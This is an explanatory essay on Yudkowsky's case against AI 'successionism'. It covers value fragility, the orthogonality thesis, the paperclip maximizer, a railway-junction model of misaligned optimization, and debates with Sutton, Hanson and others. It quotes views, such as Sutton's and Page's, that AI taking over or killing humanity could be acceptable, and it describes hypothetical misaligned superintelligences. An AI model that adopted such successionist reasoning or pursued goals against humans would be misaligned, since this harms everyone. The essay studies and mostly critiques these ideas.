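# Yudkowsky and the rationalist case that successor AIs would lack value

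## The claim that AI is humanity's natural successor

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, fitting or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Supporters often describe AI as the next stage of evolution, and some call intelligent machines humanity's children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI researcher, has argued against this view since the late 2000s. In his view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still fill the future with worthless things, leaving nothing that people care about.

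The name is recent. By one account on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, it comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The idea is older and had spread mostly in conversation. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that he kept hearing it from AI researchers at dinners and parties. He thought the believers were few but "positioned in stations of great influence", according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reported on an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor" to humankind, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Vox's reporter concluded that the view is no longer a fringe one. That seems at odds with Lanier's estimate, but neither gives a count.

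### What its holders say

The best-known academic defender is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025 and who pioneered reinforcement learning, the training of machines by trial and reward. Sutton once asked listeners to suppose that everything goes wrong: the AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. Then he asked, "is it so bad?" Humans had succeeded earlier forms of life, he said, and it was arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quote the passage as an example of what they oppose. (Nate Soares is Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the piece is an online supplement to it.)

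Sutton gave a fuller version in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

- No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human.
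- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

From these he concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, though he allows that some versions would be bad. In a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he called for embracing succession with ["courage, pride, and a sense of adventure"]. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humanity were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, its end would be OK.

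Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the other person often associated with this view. In July 2015 he and Elon Musk argued at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", somebody who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The word is modelled on "racist" and implies that preferring human survival is a prejudice.

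Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. On the first day of his testimony, he told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). His testimony calls for some caution because he was a plaintiff explaining his own motives, and these accounts offer only his word for the remark about extinction. The quarrel itself has better support. The *Times* reporters interviewed two of the party's guests, and the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page described digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic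 evolution" (recounted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*).

### Inevitability, merit and continuity

These statements combine three claims: that replacement is inevitable, that the more intelligent successor deserves to win, and that what humans care about would continue in the successor. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

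Sutton's four steps are almost entirely an argument that succession is inevitable. If the most intelligent things gather power, it doesn't follow that they ought to, or that anyone should be glad of it. Patel pressed him on this in the interview. When Sutton said that humanity's record is far from perfect and that he is therefore open to change, Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was failing and that change was needed, but would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good, but that it is "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that it evolve in the way they want.

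The argument that AIs would merit succeeding us takes two forms. Page's is that we should let the intelligences compete and the best will win. But in a contest for resources, "best" can only mean best at getting resources, a standard that weeds also meet. Sutton's argument is partly about fairness. He has argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that in some settings people should regard them as citizens rather than tools, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a University of Toronto report. Yudkowsky and Soares share much of this worry, and write that creating machines that think and feel, only to enslave them, would be a betrayal. The worry supports treating such machines decently, but it does not show that they should have the planet to themselves.

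Successionists argue least for their claim of continuity, perhaps because it seems to them to need no argument. A researcher from a major AI company made a rare explicit case for it to Vox's reporter over drinks after the symposium, saying that companies train AIs on human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on even if no humans did. In his talk, Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized the event, described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that happens to be carrying it, and said a better torch may be available. Sutton's comparison of AIs to children also suggests continuity. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

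He may be right that the feeling is a choice, but choosing it would not change what the machines did with the world. Yudkowsky's argument is aimed at continuity. He denies that knowledge, beauty, friendship or even experience would carry on by default in whatever mind turned out to be the most capable. If he is right, most of the case for merit fails too. Faggella's better torch is better only if it carries the flame, and Sutton's "best universe" needs some standard by which it is best. Without the assumption that a superintelligence would share that standard, "the more intelligent should win" becomes "whoever is most effective should win, whatever they want". A determined successionist could accept even this, and Yudkowsky has no proof that would move such a person, but he suspects that few people mean it. He thinks they are imagining strange and wonderful alien civilizations because it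 does not occur to them to imagine anything worse.

Yudkowsky agrees with Sutton that researchers can build superintelligence, and he expects it, with high probability, to kill everyone if they build it soon with anything like present methods. He disagrees with Sutton about whether humanity can hold back. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a January 2026 debate among veteran futurists at which he proposed a global treaty to halt development, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. Sutton's point that nobody governs the world counts against the plan, but such a treaty needs the agreement of the few states able to enforce it, which is much less than a worldwide consensus on how to live. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should still build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about how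 to do it.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once held a view close to the one he now attacks. As a teenager in 1996, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than humans design still smarter ones, and immediately decided to spend his life bringing it about. When people objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial. He believed his own ethics had come from thinking hard, so he was sure that a superintelligence, which could think harder, would be more moral. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he describes this as the belief that superintelligence would imply "supermorality".

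By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more formal argument for building a superintelligence. He reasoned that if real moral truths exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them and act on them, and if none exist, a world in which it kills everybody is no worse than the present one. He later wrote about this argument under the title *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and called his mysterious view of morality an embarrassing error.

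In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalls trusting that a generic superintelligence would reason its way to right and wrong, without asking where it would get the procedure for doing so. He later saw this as a practical flaw in his view. A programmer who cannot write down a method for finding moral truth also cannot write down a method for finding that method. Having a chain of AIs each build the next does not solve the problem, because the first AI would still lack the method. That first AI must start with something that makes it look for goodness rather than for something else.

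The change took several years, roughly from 2000 to 2003 according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early technical monograph, already treats benevolence as something designers must build in, and warns that an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. From 2006 to 2009, he and the economist Robin Hanson, who became one of his most persistent critics, were the two main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's essays there covered probability, evolution and the nature of morality, among other subjects. He later collected them on LessWrong, where readers know them as the Sequences. *Value is Fragile* (2009) comes near the end and draws on most of the earlier essays. In it he writes that he "once believed" the science fiction he read as a boy, in which the villains enslave aliens and robots for looking different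 and the heroes embrace every kind of mind.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this history. Yudkowsky understands the successionist case as a former believer, and he gave up the belief even though it had flattered him. But a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a dramatic and confident belief about technology has guided his work at every stage of his career, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. That is a fair reason not to take his forecasts on trust. His argument about values does not depend on his forecasting record, though, and readers can check its steps.

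### The terms of the argument

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something a person wants only because it helps to get something else. A woman running for a bus to reach her sister's birthday dinner values her sister's company for itself and the bus only instrumentally, so she stops running if her sister cancels.

A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Someone choosing between flats might give each one points for daylight and subtract points for rent, then take the flat with the highest total. No one has a complete rule of this kind in their head, so the idea is a simplification when applied to humans, but a programmer could in principle write one for a machine.

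Optimization means steering the world toward outcomes that score high on some measure. A gardener who waters, prunes and moves pots all summer to grow the greatest possible weight of tomatoes is optimizing for weight. Yudkowsky mostly uses "intelligence" to mean skill at optimization across many kinds of problem. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which often includes some wisdom or good sense, and the difference explains a fair amount of the disagreement with successionists.

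The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A skilled locksmith can let a family back into their house or rob it while they are away, and getting better at locks does not push the locksmith toward either. This example only illustrates the thesis, and the claim that it holds for minds much greater than ours needs its own defence.

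The standard example of a highly intelligent mind with a worthless goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It never has enough, so it goes on to use every atom it can reach, including the ones in human bodies, though it doesn't hate humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example famous; at the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg each said he might have thought of it first. Such a machine could look cultured for a while. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Should The Future Be Human?* that it would want to study physics to build better paperclip factories, but it would value physics only as a means to that end.

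Successionists often appeal to evolution, but natural selection is only the process by which genes that lead their carriers to leave more descendants become more common. It produced both parental love and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, because both spread genes. Some biologists used to hope that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* recounts how Yudkowsky mocked this hope as wishful thinking. An animal that held back would usually leave fewer young than its neighbours, so the restraint would die out. Even if AI is the next stage of evolution, then, that gives no reason to expect it to be a good one.

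## Why losing one human value could empty the future

If natural selection can't ensure that a successor has worthwhile values, a designer could choose them instead, but Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that values merely close to human ones probably aren't good enough. He claims that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals, his term, are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

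Fragility of value is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values can lose nearly all its worth. It goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which is only that a superintelligence could have a goal such as making paperclips. On this view, a mind could get most of human value right and still leave the universe about as empty of value as a paperclip maximizer would.

### Minds with one thing missing

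Yudkowsky gives three examples, each of a mind that has almost everything people value and lacks one part of it.

One such mind lacks boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can ever reach. A single replay might be wonderful, but Yudkowsky expects readers to find the whole dull and pointless. (He also denies that every intelligent mind would acquire boredom anyway, which needs an argument of its own.)

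Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that has the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. He compares it to the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its users the experience of whatever life they want while they float in a tank. Adding a desire for novelty would not solve the problem, because the mind could give itself the feeling of novelty while repeating the same experience.

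The remaining example is an optimizer that makes genuine discoveries but places no value on experience, so its future contains nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this one, saying he does not "quite know" it to be possible because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. Perhaps anything able to make discoveries on that scale would have to be conscious. If so, the thesis would lose this example, but the other two do not depend on it.

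Yudkowsky qualifies this: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". A future in which nobody cared for music would presumably be poorer but not worthless. He claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, and he doesn't say how many there are or how to recognize them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that the examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different from humans. At other times Yudkowsky has suggested that the point holds much more widely. He says that if you start to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI would create from it falls off rapidly. Three hand-picked examples are not enough to support this much stronger claim.

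### Sums and products

The examples also depend on an assumption about how values combine. Suppose that people care about ten features of the future, each scored from 0 to 1, and that nine of them score 1 while the last scores 0. The future is then worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if its worth is their product. Yudkowsky doesn't write down either formula, but his examples work only if something like the product is right, at least for some values.

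In an essay from *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make explicit the assumption that a future's value is the product of several factors, so one very low factor makes the whole low. Their example uses scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021. They also consider a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Three quarters of such futures come out below about 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Ordinary life offers some support for this assumption. Severe depression, for example, may make a person's life much worse than their otherwise good health, close friends and wealth would suggest.

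MacAskill and Moorhouse use the model to make a different point from Yudkowsky's. They worry about futures that humans might choose for themselves and be content with. A civilization of happy and free clones, for example, might lack most of the value that diversity would have added. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, AI is only one of many ways to lose a factor.

Value may not work like a product. Someone who thinks bliss is good in itself, wherever and however often it occurs, will add up the replays and may conclude that the mind without boredom has built something close to the best possible future. Carlsmith says various friends of his accept repetition or experience machines. So the assumption that value works like a product is an ethical judgment, and a person can reject it without misunderstanding anything about AI.

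Even when the ten scores are multiplied, the total is less brittle than the word "fragile" suggests. Halving one score only halves the total, which approaches zero only if some score does or if many fall at once (ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35). The argument therefore depends on a reason to expect that an AI would drive a neglected value to nearly zero. The usual reason is that a strong optimizer diverts resources from anything it gives no weight. Variety takes resources, and an AI that gives variety no weight will use them for something else.

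### What optimization does to a small error

Carlsmith sets out the general version of this argument, called "extremal Goodhart". Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. A slightly wrong set of values may agree well with the right one in familiar situations. But a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range, including many arrangements of the world nobody has considered, and the agreement may break down there. If it does, a world's having the highest possible score on the wrong values is no evidence of its real worth, and we should expect that world to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

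In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the problem with a simple mathematical model. In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Humans want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash. After training, the agent values three of the four outcomes exactly as humans do.

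| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The model treats optimization as moving probability toward outcomes that the agent scores highly. One way to do this is with a rule called the Boltzmann optimizer:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

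Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ before the agent acts, $g(x)$ is the agent's score for it, and $k$ is the agent's optimizing power. If all four outcomes start equally likely, then at power 10 the crash gets a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Both trains going straight gets about 8,100, and the other two outcomes get about 1,100 and 55. Dividing by the total gives the crash a probability of 70%. The expected human value is the average of the human scores, weighted by these probabilities.

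| Optimizing power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent shared human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The flawed agent does barely worse than chance at power 1, but with the same values it almost always causes the crash at power 50.

An error in an agent's values is fatal when it puts something terrible at the top of the agent's ranking, but much larger errors elsewhere may do little harm. If the agent scored the crash at 0.8, it would be badly wrong about crashes but would still rank the safe outcome highest, and at power 50 the expected human value would be 0.89. If it scored the crash at 0.91, just above the safe outcome, it would need ten times the power to do the same damage as the original agent, with expected human value again falling to 0.006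 at power 500. These two agents' scores for the crash differ by only 0.11, so calling an agent's values "slightly wrong" doesn't indicate how much harm the agent would do.

Checking the agent against human judgments provides limited assurance. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an agent that was wrong only about the worst one would agree with humans on more than 99.9% of them. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no outcome as perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement can pass an agent that drives human value to its minimum. The test can allow more error if humans would be perfectly satisfied with many different outcomes. In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough, because an agent's values could match human values except for a spike at the worst point that is too narrow for the test to detect.

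They also consider an agent that values everything humans value. Suppose a restaurant's owners care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and so does the AI that buys the ingredients. The AI may still weigh the two differently and spend the whole budget on the cheapest food, serving as many meals as possible even though customers hate them. More generally, take all the outcomes in which more of one good thing would mean less of another. Even the one humans like least would be chosen by some agent that values everything humans value. So a complete list of human values is not enough if the agent weighs them wrongly. Such an agent at least won't waste anything, and it can bring about the worst of all possible outcomes only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

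These theorems show that bad agents can pass the tests, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown that such agents are likely. They call the spiked example unnatural and expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to suit humans well. Estimating the chance of disaster would require knowing which values training tends to produce, and their model does not cover training. The model therefore does not establish Yudkowsky's claim that things will go wrong "with very high probability", though it does support caution about power. Cross and colleagues recommend looking at designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one. At the junction, picking at random between the agent's two favourite outcomes would give an expected human value of 0.45, which is poor but far better than 0.006.

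### Human values have changed before

Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and few people would say that this made the world worthless. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this point against Yudkowsky's circle in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute, had helped to fund Goertzel's open-source AI project and had given him the title of director of research. Goertzel wrote that human value is "fairly robust", has "evolved and morphed over time", already takes many forms and will probably keep evolving together with AI. He agreed that it is complex, but concluded that people should pass it on to machines by interacting with them, since so much of it is hard to put into words.

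Goertzel and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Goertzel means that human values can change a lot and remain recognizable, and history supports this. Yudkowsky asks what happens when something very powerful remakes the world to suit an altered version of those values. History is weak evidence about that, because no past society had the power to do it. Past changes in values belong near the top of the second railway table, where even an agent that prefers crashes does little harm.

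Robin Hanson took Goertzel's side on this point in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He called it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to have different values from people today, just as our values differ from our ancestors'. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose behaviour we would dislike, but that trying to set up a world government to prevent this would be even riskier.

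Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, replied to both men and called their attitude "value deathism". By deathism he meant deciding that death is acceptable, or even good, because it seems unavoidable. In his view, people were making the same mistake about value drift, which is change in what a population or its descendants care about over time. The drift could be a loss even if no one can prevent it. If future agents care about different things, they will not make the future as good by our values as it could have been, even if the change is spread over many generations.

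Nesov is right to separate the two questions, but the charge is a little unfair to Hanson. Hanson already concedes a loss when he says "not ideal", and he argues for accepting it because of the downsides of the alternative.

Hanson returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (September 2025), published the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says that their arguments "prove way too much". As he paraphrases them, nobody can predict what a mind shaped by training or natural selection will later want, most things it might want would lead it to kill us once it can, and happiness is so rare among possible minds that it would probably not even be happy. But human descendants will also change through selection and something like training. By the same reasoning, they would be joyless killers of anyone weaker, and we would have to prevent any large group of changed descendants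 from ever existing.

Some people Hanson spoke to replied that AI might change much faster than humans do. He answers that human culture changes quickly too, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures live through. Others replied that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, and he answers that culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubts that all influence over AIs has to come early, since people might spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding the behavior they like. The same doubt applies to the railway model, in which nobody can correct the agent.

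Part of Hanson's objection fails because Yudkowsky does not oppose all change. In *Value is Fragile* he writes that changing human morals for the better "requires a criterion of improvement", and that people always give up an old rule because of some higher one they also hold. Many people who turned against slavery were applying ideas of fairness and sympathy they already had to people they had left out. Existing values guide that kind of change, and a descendant who continued it might end up with very strange opinions without having lost anything. It would be different if people who cared nothing for friendship had more children until friendship disappeared. Nobody's values would have been a reason for that change, and the process could just as easily have removed something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society that kept typical early 21st-century values forever would miss a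 great deal of moral progress, while one whose values lost all connection to human values might drift "into worthlessness".

With this distinction, the argument no longer counts against every changed descendant. It still counts against human drift that isn't guided by anyone's values, if the drift goes far enough and the drifting population becomes powerful enough. Nesov accepts that conclusion, so he thinks Hanson has found a second problem rather than refuted the argument about the first.

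Their remaining disagreement is largely about the factual question of where human values come from. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat cultural change as minor compared with DNA. If our values come mostly from the human brain, our descendants will keep them for a long time without trying, but an AI has to get them from somewhere else. If they come mostly from culture, distant human descendants are less likely to keep them than it seems, and an AI that learns from human culture may start out with more of them than Yudkowsky expects.

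### Whether humans pass the test

Carlsmith asks how the argument applies to people alive now. The extremal Goodhart argument doesn't specify how large a difference in values has to be before it becomes dangerous, and humans differ from one another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups give similar advice in everyday life. With unlimited power, Carlsmith says, one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would aim for nothingness. If Yudkowsky is right that a future of experience machines would be worthless, then Carlsmith's friends who favour such futures are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to him.

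One possible reply is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without that hypothesis, a person who took the argument seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future, and then not even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky does not believe this, and Carlsmith himself thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

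But if that is so, value can survive at least some differences, even under strong optimization. An AI's values would not have to match any one person's exactly, but nobody has measured the differences between humans in a way that would show how close the match needs to be. Carlsmith suggests looking at why the differences between humans are tolerable, if they are, to get clues about which differences in an AI would be tolerable too. He is also wary of judging anyone, human or machine, by what they would do as absolute ruler of the universe. People have rarely had to meet that standard, because others were there to stop them.

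## Whether intelligence or evolution would restore human values

If a small error in a successor's values could ruin the future, people who build one carelessly have to hope that it ends up with human values anyway. It might reason its way to them. Competition might favour them, since evolution produced them once without design and could perhaps do so again. Or it might pick them up from human writing, which is full of them and which today's AIs learn from. Philosophers can assess the first possibility without experiments, because it depends on what a goal is. The other two depend more on facts about evolution and training.

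### Whether a wise mind would drop a worthless goal

Yudkowsky argues that even a very clever paperclip maximizer would not decide that paperclips are pointless and rewrite its own code, because a mind can judge a change of goals only by the goals it already has. Suppose a father is offered a drug that would make him stop loving his daughter and leave him perfectly content. He would think afterwards that he had chosen well, but he refuses because he cares about his daughter now. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer considering whether to become an art lover would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. There would be fewer, so it would keep its goal, and it would make no mistake of fact or logic.

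In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky blames the intuition that some arguments would persuade any mind on a "ghost in the machine". He writes that "the code is the AI", whereas people picture a program as orders to a separate servant, who might find them unreasonable and hand them back. Engineers can build an AI that reviews its own goals, but they also have to build the part that does the reviewing.

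He makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a transistor in a certain mind outputs +3 volts when that mind accepts an argument. Somebody could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. He could do this however good the argument was, so for any argument there is a possible mind that it would not persuade.

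This result shows only that some possible mind would ignore the best moral argument ever made, and the minds people actually build might not. Yudkowsky notes that a rule about all minds of up to a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, but engineers do not pick from that collection at random. The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to reasoning from such counts because things that work tend to resemble other things that work, such as hands and feet, which have basically the same bones.

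Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species that cares above all about making heaps of the correct size. They cannot explain what makes a size correct, but the reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers. They once built heaps of 91 and later felt that these were wrong (91 is 7 × 13). They fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103 (1,957 is 19 × 103). Now they are about to build AI, and most of them aren't worried. They argue that smarter creatures have always made better heaps, so a superintelligence would never make a heap of 8. They think even one programmed to make heaps of 91 would see its error and switch to 101 or 103.

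A machine could understand prime numbers perfectly and have no interest in pebbles. One reader objected that if the species programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would soon work out what they meant. That's true, but then it would make prime heaps because its builders had succeeded in giving it their goal. Its intelligence would only have helped it find out what the goal was.

Moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, can accept the parable's lesson, because whether 91 is prime isn't a matter of opinion either. To reject it, they must add that moral truths motivate any mind that knows them, or at least any sufficiently rational mind. Philosophers have defended versions of this claim, but it does not follow from realism alone.

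Yudkowsky's essay does not refute moral realism either, although people have cited it as if it did. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that he meant it to cover mathematics and science too. After seeing four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel, one mind may put the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and another at 2/7, because they started with different assumptions about barrels. If the barrel really is mostly red, the second mind will keep losing bets, and a mind that learns this way about everything will not get far with any goal. But a mind that is indifferent to morality can still make just as many paperclips. This gives us a reason to expect capable minds to agree about physics, but not a reason to expect them to agree about ethics.

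The argument came up again in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. His guest, lumpenspace, wants more intelligence in the world and does not mind if it replaces us. He put the chance that biological humans disappear at about 30%, probably within two generations, but the chance of a universe without value at close to zero. He said no mind able to defeat humanity would fill the universe with paperclips, because "It's boring". Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can plan for any goal and has been told to make paperclips, and asked when it would stop if nobody had programmed boredom into it.

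lumpenspace answered that such a thing would not be very intelligent. Line up a thermostat, some animals in order of complexity and a person, he said, and the goals become more varied and easier to revise along the way. A creature with "godlike means" and "insect-like ends" does not exist. But all the animals in his line came out of the same evolutionary process and share much of their ancestry, so they say little about a mind with a different origin. Shapira's counterexample was Jiro Ono, an evidently intelligent man who devotes his life to making perfect sushi. lumpenspace replied that nobody can imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting above all to be the best at sudoku. Since both men had human brains, neither example helps much.

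lumpenspace was on firmer ground when he said that self-improvement itself puts pressure on a mind's goals. Yudkowsky's reply shows why an agent would try to protect its goals, not that it would succeed, and only experience with self-modifying systems could show how often it would. But if a goal changes by accident, there is no particular reason for it to become more human.

### Whether boredom would evolve again

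Later in the debate, lumpenspace conceded that a superintelligence could have a dull goal, but said that rivals that wanted intelligence would outcompete it. Shapira answered that a paperclip maximizer would also want intelligence, as a means to its goal. It would post clever machines at its borders and fill the interior with something dumb. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake might even do worse, because it would keep putting resources into more intelligence after that had stopped helping it win.

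Yudkowsky faced an older version of this argument, in which boredom evolved because it is useful, so any mind without it will fail and die out. He answers with a distinction from *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them helped people survive and have children. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but the taste has stayed the same. *Adaptation Executors*, a short LessWrong explainer, gives the example that if taste buds maximized fitness, overfed people who lacked vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Evolution favoured people for getting calories, but it gave them a liking for sweetness, which they have whether or not it does them any good.

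He thinks the human love of novelty has a similar history. Trying new things helped our ancestors, and we inherited a desire for novelty that persists when trying new things no longer helps. An efficient agent could get the same benefits without the desire. Each time it acts, it can try something new or repeat the best thing it has found, a choice computer scientists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

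Suppose an agent eats one meal a day and cares only about the total quality of its meals. Each dish has a fixed quality, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one taste is enough to learn it. If its best dish so far scores $b$ and $n$ meals will remain after today's, trying a new dish is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{n(1-b)^2}{2} > b - \frac{1}{2}$$

The right side is what it expects to lose today by not eating its favourite. The left side is what it expects to gain over all later meals from possibly finding a better one.

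| Meals left | Quality at which it stops looking | Dishes it tries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | about 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 1,000 |

With a million meals ahead of it, the agent searches for about a thousand meals and then eats the same dish for the remaining 999,000, whereas a person would be sick of it within a week or two. A longer future makes the agent pickier, but it also spends a smaller share of its life exploring.

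The world changes, so a real agent would sometimes have to start searching again, and rivals might keep it searching for a very long time. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* asked how a paperclip maximizer could be dull if it mastered nanotechnology and space travel and learned to dismantle planets. It might well be fascinating to watch while it was developing these technologies, but it would stop inventing things once new inventions no longer brought it more paperclips.

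Yudkowsky allows that other minds could have boredom like ours. In the same comments, he gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of having our kind of boredom and a low chance of having a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer that emerged from self-improving code, or from a botched attempt at programming, he lowered these to medium, low and low. Another commenter complained that he gave no arguments for the ratings. Since he expects more from evolution than from software, evidence about what evolution tends to produce would not directly settle what AI will be like.

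### Whether blind evolution could succeed twice

Robin Hanson also commented on the essay in 2009, writing that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been "terribly unlikely and therefore terribly lucky" to produce human-like values, or thought good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. If a blind process has already produced something wonderful, then either such results are fairly common and the next stage may be fine, or we were extraordinarily lucky.

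Yudkowsky answered that the evolution of human values seems like a "moral miracle" only because we judge it by those same values. Members of any species would think themselves lucky to have ended up with the values they have. The pebble sorters, for example, would be just as amazed that evolution had happened to produce creatures who appreciate prime heaps.

That seems right, and it means that our liking our own values is not evidence either way about whether evolution tends to produce good ones. To know how often another process would produce values we could admire, we would need to see other cases, and humans are the only species we have seen that can discuss values.

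Anders Sandberg made a related argument in a panel debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026. According to the unsigned summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that humans descend from a sort of paperclip maximizer, simple cells without a nucleus. Yet natural selection "totally lost control" of humans, who do much besides spreading their genes. On this argument, people might lose control of AI in the same way and get successors far richer than anything they intended.

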